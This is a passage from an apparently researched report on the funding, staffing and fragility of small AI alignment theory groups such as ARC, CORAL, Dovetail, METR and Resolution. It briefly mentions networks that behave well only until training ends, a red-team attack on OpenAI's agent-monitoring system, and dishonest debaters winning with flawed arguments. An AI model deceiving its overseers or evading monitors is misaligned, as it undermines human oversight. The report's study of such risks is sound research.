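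In the launch announcement, Leake expected significant progress within months to years. Several researchers intended to work full time, and Leake was looking for money to hire more. It's unclear whether Orthogonal still employs anyone. A 2026 funding request from AFFINE describes two of the seminar's organizers as being from Orthogonal, but people often keep using an old affiliation.

#### CORAL

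Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, leads CORAL. The group works on learning theory for agents that are part of the world they are learning about. Standard theory usually assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses an agent considers. An agent inside the world can't meet that condition, because a complete description would have to include the agent itself.

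Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach lets a hypothesis leave parts of the environment unspecified. The agent then chooses the action with the highest guaranteed average payoff. Suppose it knows only that a machine fails between 30% and 60% of the time. Using the machine yields 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, so the average payoff is between 40 and 70. A backup always yields 50. An agent that assumed a single failure rate, say 45%, would expect 55 from the machine and use it. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 40 and 50, and uses the backup. If the machine fails only 30% of the time, the agent averages 20 less than it would have with the machine.

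CORAL has the longest confirmed funding of these small groups. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy, reported in mid-2026 that Kosoy's work was funded until about the end of 2027. The money comes from Open Philanthropy, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ALTER pays Kosoy's salary and helps with administration, but CORAL's research is now separate. The split was already under way in 2024 (ALTER, 2024).

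#### Dovetail

Dovetail also gets money from ARIA. One of its projects starts from a theorem that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Roughly, the proof works because an agent's choices reveal its beliefs. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent may press it 100 times. The agent can choose to aim for at most k openings or for more than k. If a capable agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the button must work about 30% of the time. Dovetail (2025) suggested that a fellow look for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result.

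The 2025 round offered pay equivalent to £36,000 a year for ten weeks, and some fellows could stay for a full year. Dovetail (2026) raised the rate to £62,400, or £30 an hour, so a full-time fellow would earn £12,000 in total. However, its funding required fellows to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. Altair and Harwood expected to lead about four to six people. They estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to learn the background, which leaves four weeks for research.

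Altair paid candidates who got through two interviews £200 to write a project proposal, which was meant to take six to ten hours. The proposal is a cheap test of whether someone can find good questions, which is much of the job in this field. Altair would like to hire people full time for at least a year but lacked the money in early 2025.

#### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how powerful AI systems might come into conflict, and how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Much of its theory concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a negotiation that leave every side at least as well off, without anyone having to predict how the negotiators will behave.

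For example, two companies let their AI systems negotiate a contract. If the talks fail, a legal battle costs each company $50 million. The companies agree beforehand that their systems will bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement, but that failed talks will lead to arbitration, which has the same odds of winning and costs each company only $20 million. If talks fail 10% of the time, each company saves $3 million on average. Both save money as long as talks sometimes fail, so neither has to estimate the failure rate.

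These agreements can backfire if the systems bargain harder because failure does less damage. If the failure rate rose from 10% to above 25%, both companies would lose more on average than before. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk have been studying when attempts to promote these agreements could undermine them, and are drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

However, much of the center's recent research is experimental, including work on why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. The two grants named in its 2025 review both supported experiments on what makes models spiteful. For 2026, it planned to hire one to three experimental researchers and one person to study when to intervene, but it listed no new position in bargaining theory. It was also recovering from two leadership changes in 2025.

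#### Staff, money and status

| Group | Paid theorists | Money | Funders | Last hiring found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Not found | $5.4–7.7 million a year for all of MIRI, 2019–2023 | Open Philanthropy and others | 2019, for all research | Closed June 2024 |
| Team at Resolution | 5 (2026) | Not found | Resolution | Planned in 2026 | Active in 2026 |
| Orthogonal | Not found | Not found | Long-Term Future Fund (founder's own grant) | At launch | Unclear |
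| CORAL | Not found | Not found | AI Security Institute, ARIA, Open Philanthropy | Not found | Active in mid-2026, with funding to about the end of 2027 |
| Dovetail | 2 leaders and about 4–6 others (summer 2026) | $60,000 grant for 2024–25; later budget not found | Long-Term Future Fund, then ARIA | May 2026 | Fellowship due to end by mid-August 2026; later status not found |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Not found | Sought $400,000 for 2026; total not found | Donors, with grants for some experiments | Planned for 2026 | Active around the end of 2025; later status not found |

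The table leaves out Principles of Intelligence and Iliad, which also have paid research posts.

### Is this work too far from real systems?

A skeptical donor can point out that AI developers train neural networks whose goals nobody knows how to write down, while many of these theorems start with an agent whose goals and beliefs are already given. A developer can't use Löb's theorem to decide what to change in a training run. Even if the theory eventually becomes useful in practice, that may happen too late. Gillen concedes that the Resolution team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety research in general.

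Defenders reply that the work is general on purpose, because a theorem about all capable agents would still apply if developers replaced today's networks with something else. Gillen also argues that AI developers, unlike most other engineers, lack the theory to reason precisely about untested situations. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* adds that everyone who considers AI an existential risk relies on conceptual arguments, which are too imprecise to show how to proceed safely. Formal versions of these arguments might show how, or might reveal that an argument doesn't work.

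The defenders can also point to past influence. An employee who joined the debate over MIRI's 2025 fundraiser called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas have become basic to how researchers discuss agency. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Garrabrant co-wrote, is a good example. It explains how training could produce a network that has its own goals and behaves well only until training ends. Researchers now test neural networks for this kind of deception. But the paper is mainly a careful conceptual argument, so it is better evidence for paying people to clarify ideas than for paying them to prove theorems about ideal agents.

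MIRI's leaders want governments to halt AI development, which would give slow research the time it needs. One commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least act as fiscal sponsor for such research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organization still supported some alignment research and was open to projects that would pay off only after a halt. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it good that the field existed.

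The case for donating to agent foundations depends heavily on the chance that superintelligence is a long way off. Suppose the work helps only if superintelligence is at least fifteen years away, and a donor puts the chance of that at 20%. To match a project that helps equally whether superintelligence comes early or late, the work would have to do five times as much good when it does help. That requirement isn't absurd if the field lacks basic concepts, which experiments alone may not supply. A donor who puts the chance at 2% would need a factor of fifty, and would also have to believe that today's small groups can make progress that later researchers couldn't quickly repeat.

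AI assistance could shorten the wait. The commenter who drafted the open letter wanted theorists to be ready for a period when AI could speed up their research. Gillen gives the use of AI as one reason for joining Resolution, but isn't sure how much it will help. An AI system can search for a proof once someone has stated the theorem, but in agent foundations people often don't yet know what the theorem should be.

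## How these organizations lose leaders, staff and money

MIRI closed its theory team although it could have afforded to keep it. Since 2022, ARC has lost its founder for more than two years, a $1.25 million grant and the team that attracted the most money, but it is still running.

### Christiano leaves and comes back

The founder of a small theory group often chooses the research question, recruits the staff and persuades the donors. If the founder leaves, the group may have to replace all of that at once.

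In April 2024 the US government named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. ARC had stopped hiring three months earlier, but any connection to his departure from ARC is speculation.

Several things made it easier for Jacob Hilton to take over as executive director. He was already a senior researcher and the highest earner on ARC's 2023 tax return, at about $299,000. Christiano had taken no salary that year, so ARC saved nothing when he left, but it was already paying Hilton and didn't have to find money for a new director. Mark Xu, one of the two people who understood the agenda best, was still on the staff in 2024. Christiano also kept his seat on the board, although ARC's next return listed him as working only 15 minutes a week.

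ARC's research continued without Christiano as director. A researcher who first interned at the Alignment Research Center in 2022 wrote on its blog that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since that internship. The researcher isn't a neutral judge of ARC, but the 2026 paper on random networks supports the claim. The blog also names Christiano as a collaborator on some of ARC's later research, so these two years show that ARC can manage without him as director but don't show whether it can manage without his ideas.

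Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and Hilton stayed as vice president of research, so ARC still has someone who has run it before. Christiano also began looking for a chief of staff to take over most of the non-research work, including recruitment, communication and fundraising. If that works, a future director would have less to learn.

A director can also leave gradually, by giving the organization fewer hours. Christiano promised to make ARC's research his main focus for six months, and said he might later spend more time advising governments and AI developers. He still advises the government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which also makes him a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company. In his government role, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and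 all model evaluations to limit conflicts of interest.

Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that rapid progress in AI could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Someone who believes this should be willing to change jobs whenever another one looks more useful. That is probably good for the world, but it makes it risky for an organization to depend on them.

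### The grant ARC gave back

When a donor collapses, a nonprofit can lose the money it was expecting, and the donor's creditors may also want back the money the nonprofit has already received.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022, enough to cover more than ten months of ARC's spending that year. The exchange went bankrupt that November, owing its customers billions of dollars.

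The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $1.25 million in funding from FTX while FTX's bankruptcy proceeded. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, even if not legally. In 2024 it gave the money to the bankruptcy estate, after deducting its legal and administrative costs.

ARC called this decision particularly straightforward because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters would fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant was for the same amount, which may be a coincidence.

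A group that had used the FTX money to hire people would have had to raise $1.25 million to repay the grant, and more to keep paying the new staff. ARC acknowledged that the moral question is harder for such organizations. Timing and Christiano's reputation with other funders helped ARC a great deal.

ARC also said it might change its mind if FTX's customers unexpectedly got all their money back. The estate expected to have up to $16.3 billion, against about $11 billion owed to customers and other non-governmental creditors. Most customers were due to receive about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, so by that measure they would be repaid in full. Fortune (2025) reports that payments to customers with smaller claims began in February 2025.

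The 118% is based on prices from November 2022, when cryptocurrencies were cheap. A customer with one bitcoin, then worth about $17,000, would get about $20,000, but a bitcoin cost more than $90,000 by the time payments began. Many customers were still much worse off than if FTX had kept their coins, so ARC's decision to give away money it could arguably have kept holds up fairly well.

### The evaluations team becomes METR

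When an organization does both theory and practical work, donors may prefer the practical work. ARC's evaluations team measured what AI models could do and how dangerous they might be. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended a $1.4 million grant for that team alone. Including the Founders Pledge grant, donors gave ARC at least $3.2 million for evaluations rather than theory.

The team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organization, and took the name METR that December. METR's first tax return, summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million for 2024, compared with ARC's $5.2 million. METR's revenue probably includes the $4.55 million that ARC transferred to it. Without that money, it would have been about $9.1 million, or 74% more than ARC's.

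The gap has probably grown since. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for ARC's theory program and overhead for 29 years at 2024 costs.

METR's work understandably appeals to donors. It tests new models before their release and reviews the risk reports that AI developers write. In one project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. ARC, by contrast, took four years to develop its cumulant method.

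ARC lost people as well as income. In 2024, six of METR's best-paid staff were also paid by a related organization, almost certainly ARC. ARC's administrative costs were also spread over fewer staff. Its overhead in 2024 equaled more than a quarter of what it spent on the theory program.

ARC and METR separated slowly and on friendly terms, which limited the damage. The staff left in May 2024, about eight months after the announcement, so both sides had time to divide the money and the work. Kyle Scott was treasurer of both organizations that year, and both paid him. Christiano served on METR's board and advised it, but he is no longer affiliated with it.

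The theorists may not have lost much. Most of the money that left with the evaluations team was probably never available for theory, and ARC still had more than a year's runway at the end of 2024. Its leaders could also concentrate on one kind of work. But ARC lost some protection when the team left, because a popular team attracts donors who might later become interested in the organization's other work.

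### Betting on one agenda

Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%. To achieve them, its researchers would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, including networks trained on real-world data, and use these explanations to answer questions they can't answer by sampling. They would have to do this before AI systems became better than people at nearly everything, including alignment research.

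The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, even if nobody has found it. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behavior. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. If its probability were 40%, the rest of the plan would need a 25% chance of working in time for the whole plan to have a 10% chance.

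ARC's plan will probably fail, but Christiano sees it as a backup. He thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that ARC has the most promising plan for that case. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, which would mean a 0.4% chance that ARC makes the difference. Winer's estimate of a 1% chance that ARC helps prevent a catastrophe is somewhat higher, though it sounds very pessimistic.

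#### How soon ARC might know

Christiano also thinks that if ARC fails, its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't give a figure, but if half of all failures became clear that quickly, a 90% chance of failure would mean a 45% chance of ARC learning by about mid-2027 that its main plan doesn't work. Some of the MATS scholars ARC hopes to hire by September 2027 may therefore be training for an agenda that will have ended by then.

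An early answer would let ARC and its donors stop spending money on the wrong thing, but the answer may not be clear. When sampling did better in the first round of ARC's contest, the organizers changed the networks, which was a sensible way to learn more about where the methods work. Researchers can nearly always find a sensible next step like this, though, and it is hard to say how many such steps should count as a failure.

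The decision would also fall largely to Christiano, who proposed much of the agenda. The other two board members could overrule him, but ARC's 2024 return also listed them at a quarter of an hour a week each, or 13 hours a year, which is too little time to check much mathematics. ARC could partly solve this by writing down in advance which results would make it stop and asking outside mathematicians to judge whether it had reached that point.

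#### Why a single agenda is risky

An organization with a single research agenda hires, raises money and builds its reputation around that agenda. If the agenda fails, the staff's most specialized knowledge loses much of its value, and donors have the least reason to give.

Suppose another organization runs five unrelated projects, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, compared with 90% for a single project. If ARC split its staff five ways, however, each project would get one researcher, and its chance of success would probably fall well below 10%. Donors can spread their risk by giving to five organizations, but employees can't work full time for all five, so the staff bear most of the risk of having only one agenda.

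ARC's researchers have already replaced their central question once and the organization survived, which is somewhat reassuring. Many of its staff are mathematicians and physicists whose skills would still be useful if one conjecture failed.

### Losing researchers

ARC's researchers leave fairly often. At least four, counting Christiano, left between June 2023 and September 2026, while the team usually had three to five members. That is roughly one departure a year for every four researchers.

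The clearest documented moves are to government and nonprofits, although the obvious worry is that AI developers will hire the theorists away. Christiano left ARC for the government. He and Hilton had both come to ARC from OpenAI, where Hilton worked on training models from human feedback and on interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, and later left the institute for the nonprofit that became Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the government job his favorite so far and says he left for family reasons, so a higher salary might not have kept him there.

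The US government usually can't match ARC's pay. In 2024 the top salary on its main pay scale was $191,900, and four of ARC's five paid researchers earned more than that. METR doesn't pay much more than ARC. Its best-paid technical employee earned $244,000 from METR that year, while Eric Neyman earned $239,000 at ARC. People who move between these employers are more likely to be moving for the work than for higher pay.

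AI developers can offer shares as well as a salary, and a small nonprofit that tries to match their offers may soon run out of money to pay its staff. The five researchers on ARC's 2024 payroll earned about $220,000 on average. If a developer had offered each of them $500,000 a year, matching the offers would have cost ARC another $1.4 million a year and cut its runway at the end of 2024 from 16 months to about ten.

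ARC has to rely on people who would turn down higher pay elsewhere. It has some, including Hilton and Christiano. But someone who accepted a lower salary at 27 may not accept one while raising two children in Berkeley.

#### One departure from a team of five or fifty

When one researcher leaves a team of five, the team loses 20% of its staff and 40% of its working relationships, because each person belongs to four of the ten pairs. In a team of fifty, one departure removes 2% of the staff and 4% of the pairs.

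Then the team has to find a replacement. Suppose it tries out candidates in ten-week visits, one after another, and a third of them stay. It would need three visits on average, or 30 weeks. A team of five would lose 11.5% of its 260 person-weeks in a year, while a team of fifty would lose 1.2%.

The larger danger is that several people leave in the same year. If each researcher has a 25% chance of leaving, close to ARC's recent rate, the chance that a team of five loses at least two people is:

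1 − 0.75⁵ − 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴ = 0.37

| | Team of five | Team of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lost in one departure | 20% | 2% |
| Working pairs lost in one departure | 40% | 4% |
| Year's research time lost in a 30-week vacancy | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Chance of losing at least 40% of the team in a year | 37% | 1.4% |

The last row assumes that people decide independently whether to leave. But a failed agenda or a popular leader's departure could make many people leave at once, so the risk for a team of fifty is much higher than 1.4% if everyone there depends on the same agenda or leader. A large organization is more likely, however, to have several agendas and leaders.

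The averages also don't show who leaves. If only two people fully understand the agenda, as was roughly true at ARC, losing one of them does far more harm than losing a newcomer. Xu had left by September 2026, so if Christiano hadn't come back, ARC would have had neither on its staff. A team can reduce this risk by writing down what such people know, but that can be slow, as Matolcsi found.

### The case for staying small

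Small groups also have advantages, mainly that people can easily talk to each other. If every pair of colleagues needs 15 minutes a week to keep up with each other's work, each member of a five-person team spends an hour a week on this. In a team of fifty, each person would spend more than 12 hours, about 30% of a 40-hour week. Large organizations avoid this by creating separate teams with managers, but then many researchers no longer know what the others are doing. That matters a great deal in theoretical research, where a remark from someone working on a different problem may save months of work.

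A small group can also follow one idea for years without satisfying several departments. ARC could make beating random sampling its central goal because nearly everyone there was working on related questions. An organization of fifty people would probably have kept several older projects going, partly to avoid telling the staff on those projects that their work was ending.

A small group's most important advantage may be that it can shut down easily. If ARC's researchers find out that their conjecture is false, only a handful of people will need new jobs, and most of them have skills that other employers want. The director of a larger organization would have to consider fifty employees, office leases and donors who expect a new plan. That director would be very tempted to find the organization another purpose, even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

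Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly, so he evidently thinks five researchers are too few for its goals. Growth would make each departure less harmful, but it would also make stopping harder. ARC would be growing during the same months in which it may learn that its plan has failed. Hiring people as visitors first is a reasonable compromise.

A donor who cares about the field as a whole may not mind if individual groups are fragile. If ten groups each pursue a different idea and one closes, nine ideas remain and the researchers who lost their jobs can apply to the other groups. This spreads the risk only if the groups don't all fail for the same reason. Ten groups that depend on the same two funders could all run out of money in the same year, even if their research is very different.

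## How Timaeus and Simplex became part of larger institutions

Timaeus and Simplex were independent in the summer of 2025. A year later, Timaeus's leaders had helped found a much larger nonprofit funded by one very large grant, and Simplex was recruiting as a team inside a rich foundation.

### From Sequent to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau joined him from the institute's alignment team, and Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi joined from Timaeus. On June 10 the seven launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they renamed Resolution two weeks later. Resolution says its new name refers both to a classic method for proving theorems by computer and to resolution of singularities, a technique in algebraic geometry that substitutes a smooth shape for one with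 sharp points or crossings. Watanabe's singular learning theory depends on this technique.

At the launch, Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By August they had $160 million, an office and almost 30 staff, and had merged with Timaeus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had about twenty people in the spring, and three of Resolution's founders and some other researchers came from the institute. If everyone at Timaeus moved over, Resolution had hired at most a handful of people from outside Timaeus and the institute by August.

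Resolution plans to hire many more people. A July listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes it as growing to more than 60 staff in six months, though an AI system wrote the description. Going from 30 people in August to 60 in January would take about six hires a month, as many as ARC makes in four years. In August Resolution was also looking for a chief operating officer, and the backgrounds it suggested included growing a research nonprofit from 20 people to 200.

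The founders want to keep what makes small theory groups productive, so they chose a federated structure. A handful of research directors each run one area, with a lot of freedom over its research, hiring and culture, and all report to Irving. In late June Irving listed six areas for 80,000 Hours: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and personas (clusters of traits that tend to go together in a model's behavior). Irving thinks a few people can be enough for one area, so a theorist at Resolution might work in a team no bigger than ARC within a much larger organization.

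### The $160 million grant

Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving has a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Resolution has no other funder yet. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

This is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is almost as much as the $168 million it committed to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in all of 2024.

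Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025, so Resolution's full grant is 64 times as large and the base alone 43 times. A yearly comparison would be fairer, but neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has announced how many years the grant covers. In the same period, Coefficient Giving granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. If Resolution's base also covers two to three years, it provides $36 million to $54 million a year, or 14 to 22 times what Timaeus had.

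How long the money lasts depends heavily on how much computing Resolution buys. The table is based on an assumed cost of $500,000 a year per employee, including benefits, office space and other overhead.

| Staff | Spending on computing | Yearly cost | Base lasts | Full grant lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | $20 million | 5.4 years | 8 years |
| 40 | Same as on staff | $40 million | 2.7 years | 4 years |
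| 80 | None | $40 million | 2.7 years | 4 years |
| 80 | Same as on staff | $80 million | 1.4 years | 2 years |

Resolution started with fewer than 40 people, so the money should last somewhat longer than this. But its founders want to spend heavily on AI systems that help with research, so the rows that leave out computing costs are unrealistic. At full size, Resolution could well have about two years of runway, not much more than the 16 months ARC had at the end of 2024.

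#### How carefully could anyone check it in six weeks?

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The staff argue that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. They also think AI could transform the world within a few years, in which case a six-month investigation would use up a good part of the time left.

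Six weeks is still a short time to examine plans for half a dozen branches of mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Coefficient Giving already knew some of the people, because it had been Timaeus's main funder since January 2025, and Irving had helped develop one of the standard methods for training AI models from human feedback. It probably judged the founders more than the details of their research, much as Gleave did with a far smaller sum in 2024.

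Holding back $52 million gives the funder some protection, but hiring and computing needs are measures of growth, not of research quality. A director who wants the rest of the money has a reason to hire quickly, even if the first researchers haven't found anything yet. The funder may have had no better option, because good evidence about the research could take years.

#### Where the next money would come from

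Resolution's founders want to be ready to raise at least ten times their initial goal, or $1 billion to $1.5 billion, if the early work succeeds. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to all its grantees in technical AI safety, security and field-building together, so Resolution would probably need other donors as well.

The founders also hope for money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's own next wave of funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development is now, if not earlier. But a slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares that are supposed to pay for Resolution's growth. Donors who worry about AI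 may be happy to accept that loss, but they would have less to give.

### What happened to Timaeus

Timaeus's last hiring round closed on April 30, 41 days before the launch. Timaeus had planned to make its first offers by late May, for jobs starting in June or sooner. So an applicant could have accepted a job at a mostly remote group of twenty people and, within weeks, learned that its leaders were starting a large organization centered on Berkeley.

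It's unclear what happened to the applicants. Some may have been among Resolution's first staff, and others may have had to apply again when Resolution opened its first round in late June. It's also unclear how much Timaeus's leaders could have told them. If Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant after the launch, the first conversation about it took place no earlier than April 29, the day before applications closed. But the founders must have discussed joining forces for some time before June 10, and anyone deciding in May whether to leave another job would have wanted to know about those discussions.

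Existing staff faced some of the same uncertainty. The hourly contracts that Timaeus offered in January 2026 had funding for six to twelve months, so the first would have run out around July, in the middle of the merger. Resolution could easily afford to renew them but didn't have to.

The legal details of the merger aren't public either. Timaeus started as a project under a fiscal sponsor. If it was still one when it merged, it had no separate legal existence, and the sponsor would have had to agree to transfer any remaining money. If it had become an independent charity, its board could have merged it into Resolution or closed it and passed on its assets. Either way, donors who gave specifically for singular learning theory could reasonably ask whether their money still pays for it. By September, Resolution's job advertisements mentioned Timaeus only as a place where some of Resolution's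 founders had worked.

### What Resolution pays

Resolution pays far more than the small theory groups. The clearest figures are in Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a September 2026 advertisement for jobs in Berkeley. It gives one salary for each of five levels:

| Level | Salary | Who would typically join at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | $236,000 | Scientists who can carry out a well-defined project on their own |
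| L4 | $346,000 | The same, with more experience |
| L5 | $451,000 | People who can lead a larger and vaguer area of work |
| L6 | $670,000 | Exceptional candidates |
| L7 | $930,000 | Exceptional candidates |

These are salaries for philosophers, and Resolution may pay mathematicians or engineers differently. Still, the lowest is higher than the $200,000 maximum that Timaeus advertised for scientists and engineers a few months earlier. The highest is more than twice the $400,000 maximum at ARC and Simplex. Even a general operations job at Resolution paid $198,000.

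Resolution says it can't match the shares that AI developers offer, but its salaries could attract people from those companies and from universities who would never have considered working for what Timaeus paid. The salaries also put pressure on ARC, whose runway would shrink quickly if it tried to match them.

Resolution's hiring process is much shorter than ARC's. Applicants send a CV and a cover letter, have a short interview, take a paid test, talk to senior staff and provide references. It has no equivalent of ARC's ten-week visits, which an organization that wants to hire six people a month couldn't easily run. Resolution relies more on candidates' past research, which should work fairly well for candidates with a record in a similar field. It's riskier for someone changing fields, such as a philosopher who has never worked on AI.

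### The case for size

The founders mainly argue that different kinds of theory make up for each other's limitations. Their best example combines Timaeus's work with scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems too capable for them to supervise alone. Singular learning theory might show when during training a small intervention would have the largest effect, but it can't show which behavior to aim for. People might use scalable oversight to decide that.

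One form of scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when he worked at OpenAI, a colleague tested the idea with human debaters and physics problems. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake. Nobody could find the mistake, including the person making the argument, so the honest debater had no convincing reply. This problem still has no good solution.

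Suppose complexity theorists found new rules for debate under which honesty is always the best strategy. AI developers would still need learning theorists to work out whether training leads models to that strategy or to some other stable pattern of play. If neither group of theorists knows what the other needs, the complexity theorists might spend a year on a proof that is useless in practice.

The founders fear that separate organizations would exchange ideas only every six months, or six times in three years. People in one building could hold weekly discussions, or about 150 over the same period.

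However, the founders' main evidence is their own experience of working together when some were at Timaeus and the others were in the British government. That experience shows that the two fields have something to offer each other, but also that people with separate employers can collaborate well enough to discover this. The federated structure weakens the argument further, because the more freedom directors have to choose their own questions, staff and culture, the more their teams resemble the separate organizations that Resolution is supposed to improve on. People from different teams will meet at lunch, but ARC's researchers already meet people from other organizations that way in Constellation.

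Security is a stronger reason to be large. The founders expect AI developers to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and share them only with outsiders who can protect them. Good protection is expensive, and its cost doesn't depend much on how many researchers use the model. If it cost $2 million a year, it would nearly double ARC's 2024 costs but add only 5% to a $40 million budget. Resolution was advertising for a security engineer by July.

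Even excellent security doesn't guarantee access to a developer's models, because the developer may not be free to decide who can use them. Tight security may also make Resolution less useful to everyone else. The founders would like to share their research software with smaller groups, but say they don't know whether they can do so and still meet developers' security requirements.

The last advantage is fundraising. The founders were clearly right about this, since they raised more than their initial goal in about two months. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, and one grant of $160 million takes much less work to arrange than 64 grants the size of Timaeus's 2025 budget. But this is mostly an advantage over other applicants, and the field doesn't necessarily gain anything if a small group loses a grant because investigating it would take as long as investigating Resolution.

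The founders acknowledge this advantage and want to offset it. They have promised to recommend smaller groups to funders, and the base grant includes a small budget for regranting. If that budget were 2% of the base grant, or about $2.2 million, it would almost have covered ARC's theory program and overhead for 2024. Smaller groups would then depend partly on an organization that competes with them for staff, so some might hesitate to criticize its research.

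#### Why not join an AI developer?

The founders could have had money, security and the best models by joining a large AI developer. They give two reasons for staying outside. They might find that alignment is very difficult, and it would be easier to say so loudly from an independent organization. They also think the developers' safety teams have settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental.

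Irving later told 80,000 Hours that the launch announcement wrongly suggested they might speak out only at the end. He wants to publish obstacles throughout and celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists may find this easier than most, because some of their field's most famous results show why whole families of methods can't settle its central question.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch partly because an independent group can raise the alarm if leading developers do something dangerous. The new agent foundations team was more skeptical. Gillen expects its members to disagree with other parts of Resolution about research priorities, and says Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions about whether its work could speed up AI in general. It is a good sign for the federated structure that a team disagrees publicly with its employer before it has properly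 started, but the structure won't really be tested until a disagreement affects someone's budget.

### Who bears the costs

Resolution's founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and leave fewer openings for newcomers.

How much they worsen the shortage depends on where their staff come from. So far, many have come from other alignment organizations. The UK AI Security Institute lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team, which had run a £30 million grant program for outside researchers. Irving says the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, so the people who left may be especially hard to replace.

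If later hires come mainly from universities and AI developers, Resolution will increase the number of alignment theorists. Irving hopes to recruit very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, and thinks few of the best people in those fields have ever tried to solve alignment. He believes their most useful skill is inventing good definitions, which may carry over quickly to a new subject. He also thinks AI developers employ so many safety researchers that many of them would do more good in a government or a nonprofit. Resolution can afford to attract people from both universities and AI developers, which the small groups mostly can't.

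Early-career researchers have more reason to worry. Timaeus used to hire research assistants on short contracts, and some of its founders' first applicants had little experience. Even the lowest level in Resolution's philosophy job advertisement is for people who can already run a project from start to finish. However, Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later, which it can do because research directors have a say in whom they hire.

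The founders partly agree with the critics. They write that healthy sciences mix generations, and that new ideas will be worth even more once AI can do much of the routine research. They have asked for suggestions on how the field could create posts for young researchers with their own agendas. With $108 million, they could also fund some themselves. Ten two-year posts at $150,000 a year would cost $3 million, or less than 3% of the base grant. Finding mentors would be harder, because Resolution has hired the people best able to mentor to work on other things.

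### Simplex moves into Astera

Simplex changed with much less publicity. In August 2025 it was an Astera grantee, and by the following spring it was recruiting as an Astera team. Neither organization has publicly explained when or why this happened, or whether Simplex is still a separate legal entity.

The obvious attraction is money. Astera Institute has an endowment of more than $3 billion. Spending 4% of that each year would probably leave the endowment intact and provide $120 million a year, enough to match Resolution's whole grant every 16 months. Eight people at $400,000 each, including overhead, would cost $3.2 million a year, or less than 3% of Astera's yearly spending. Even if a market crash cut the endowment by a third, Astera could easily pay for Simplex.

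A host may also influence what a team studies. Simplex's current topics include biological intelligence, and Astera runs a neuroscience program. But Shai trained as a neuroscientist and had already told Mahalingam in 2025 that Simplex's theory might apply to brains. The founders may have chosen Astera because it shared this interest. So far there is no sign that Astera has drawn them away from alignment.

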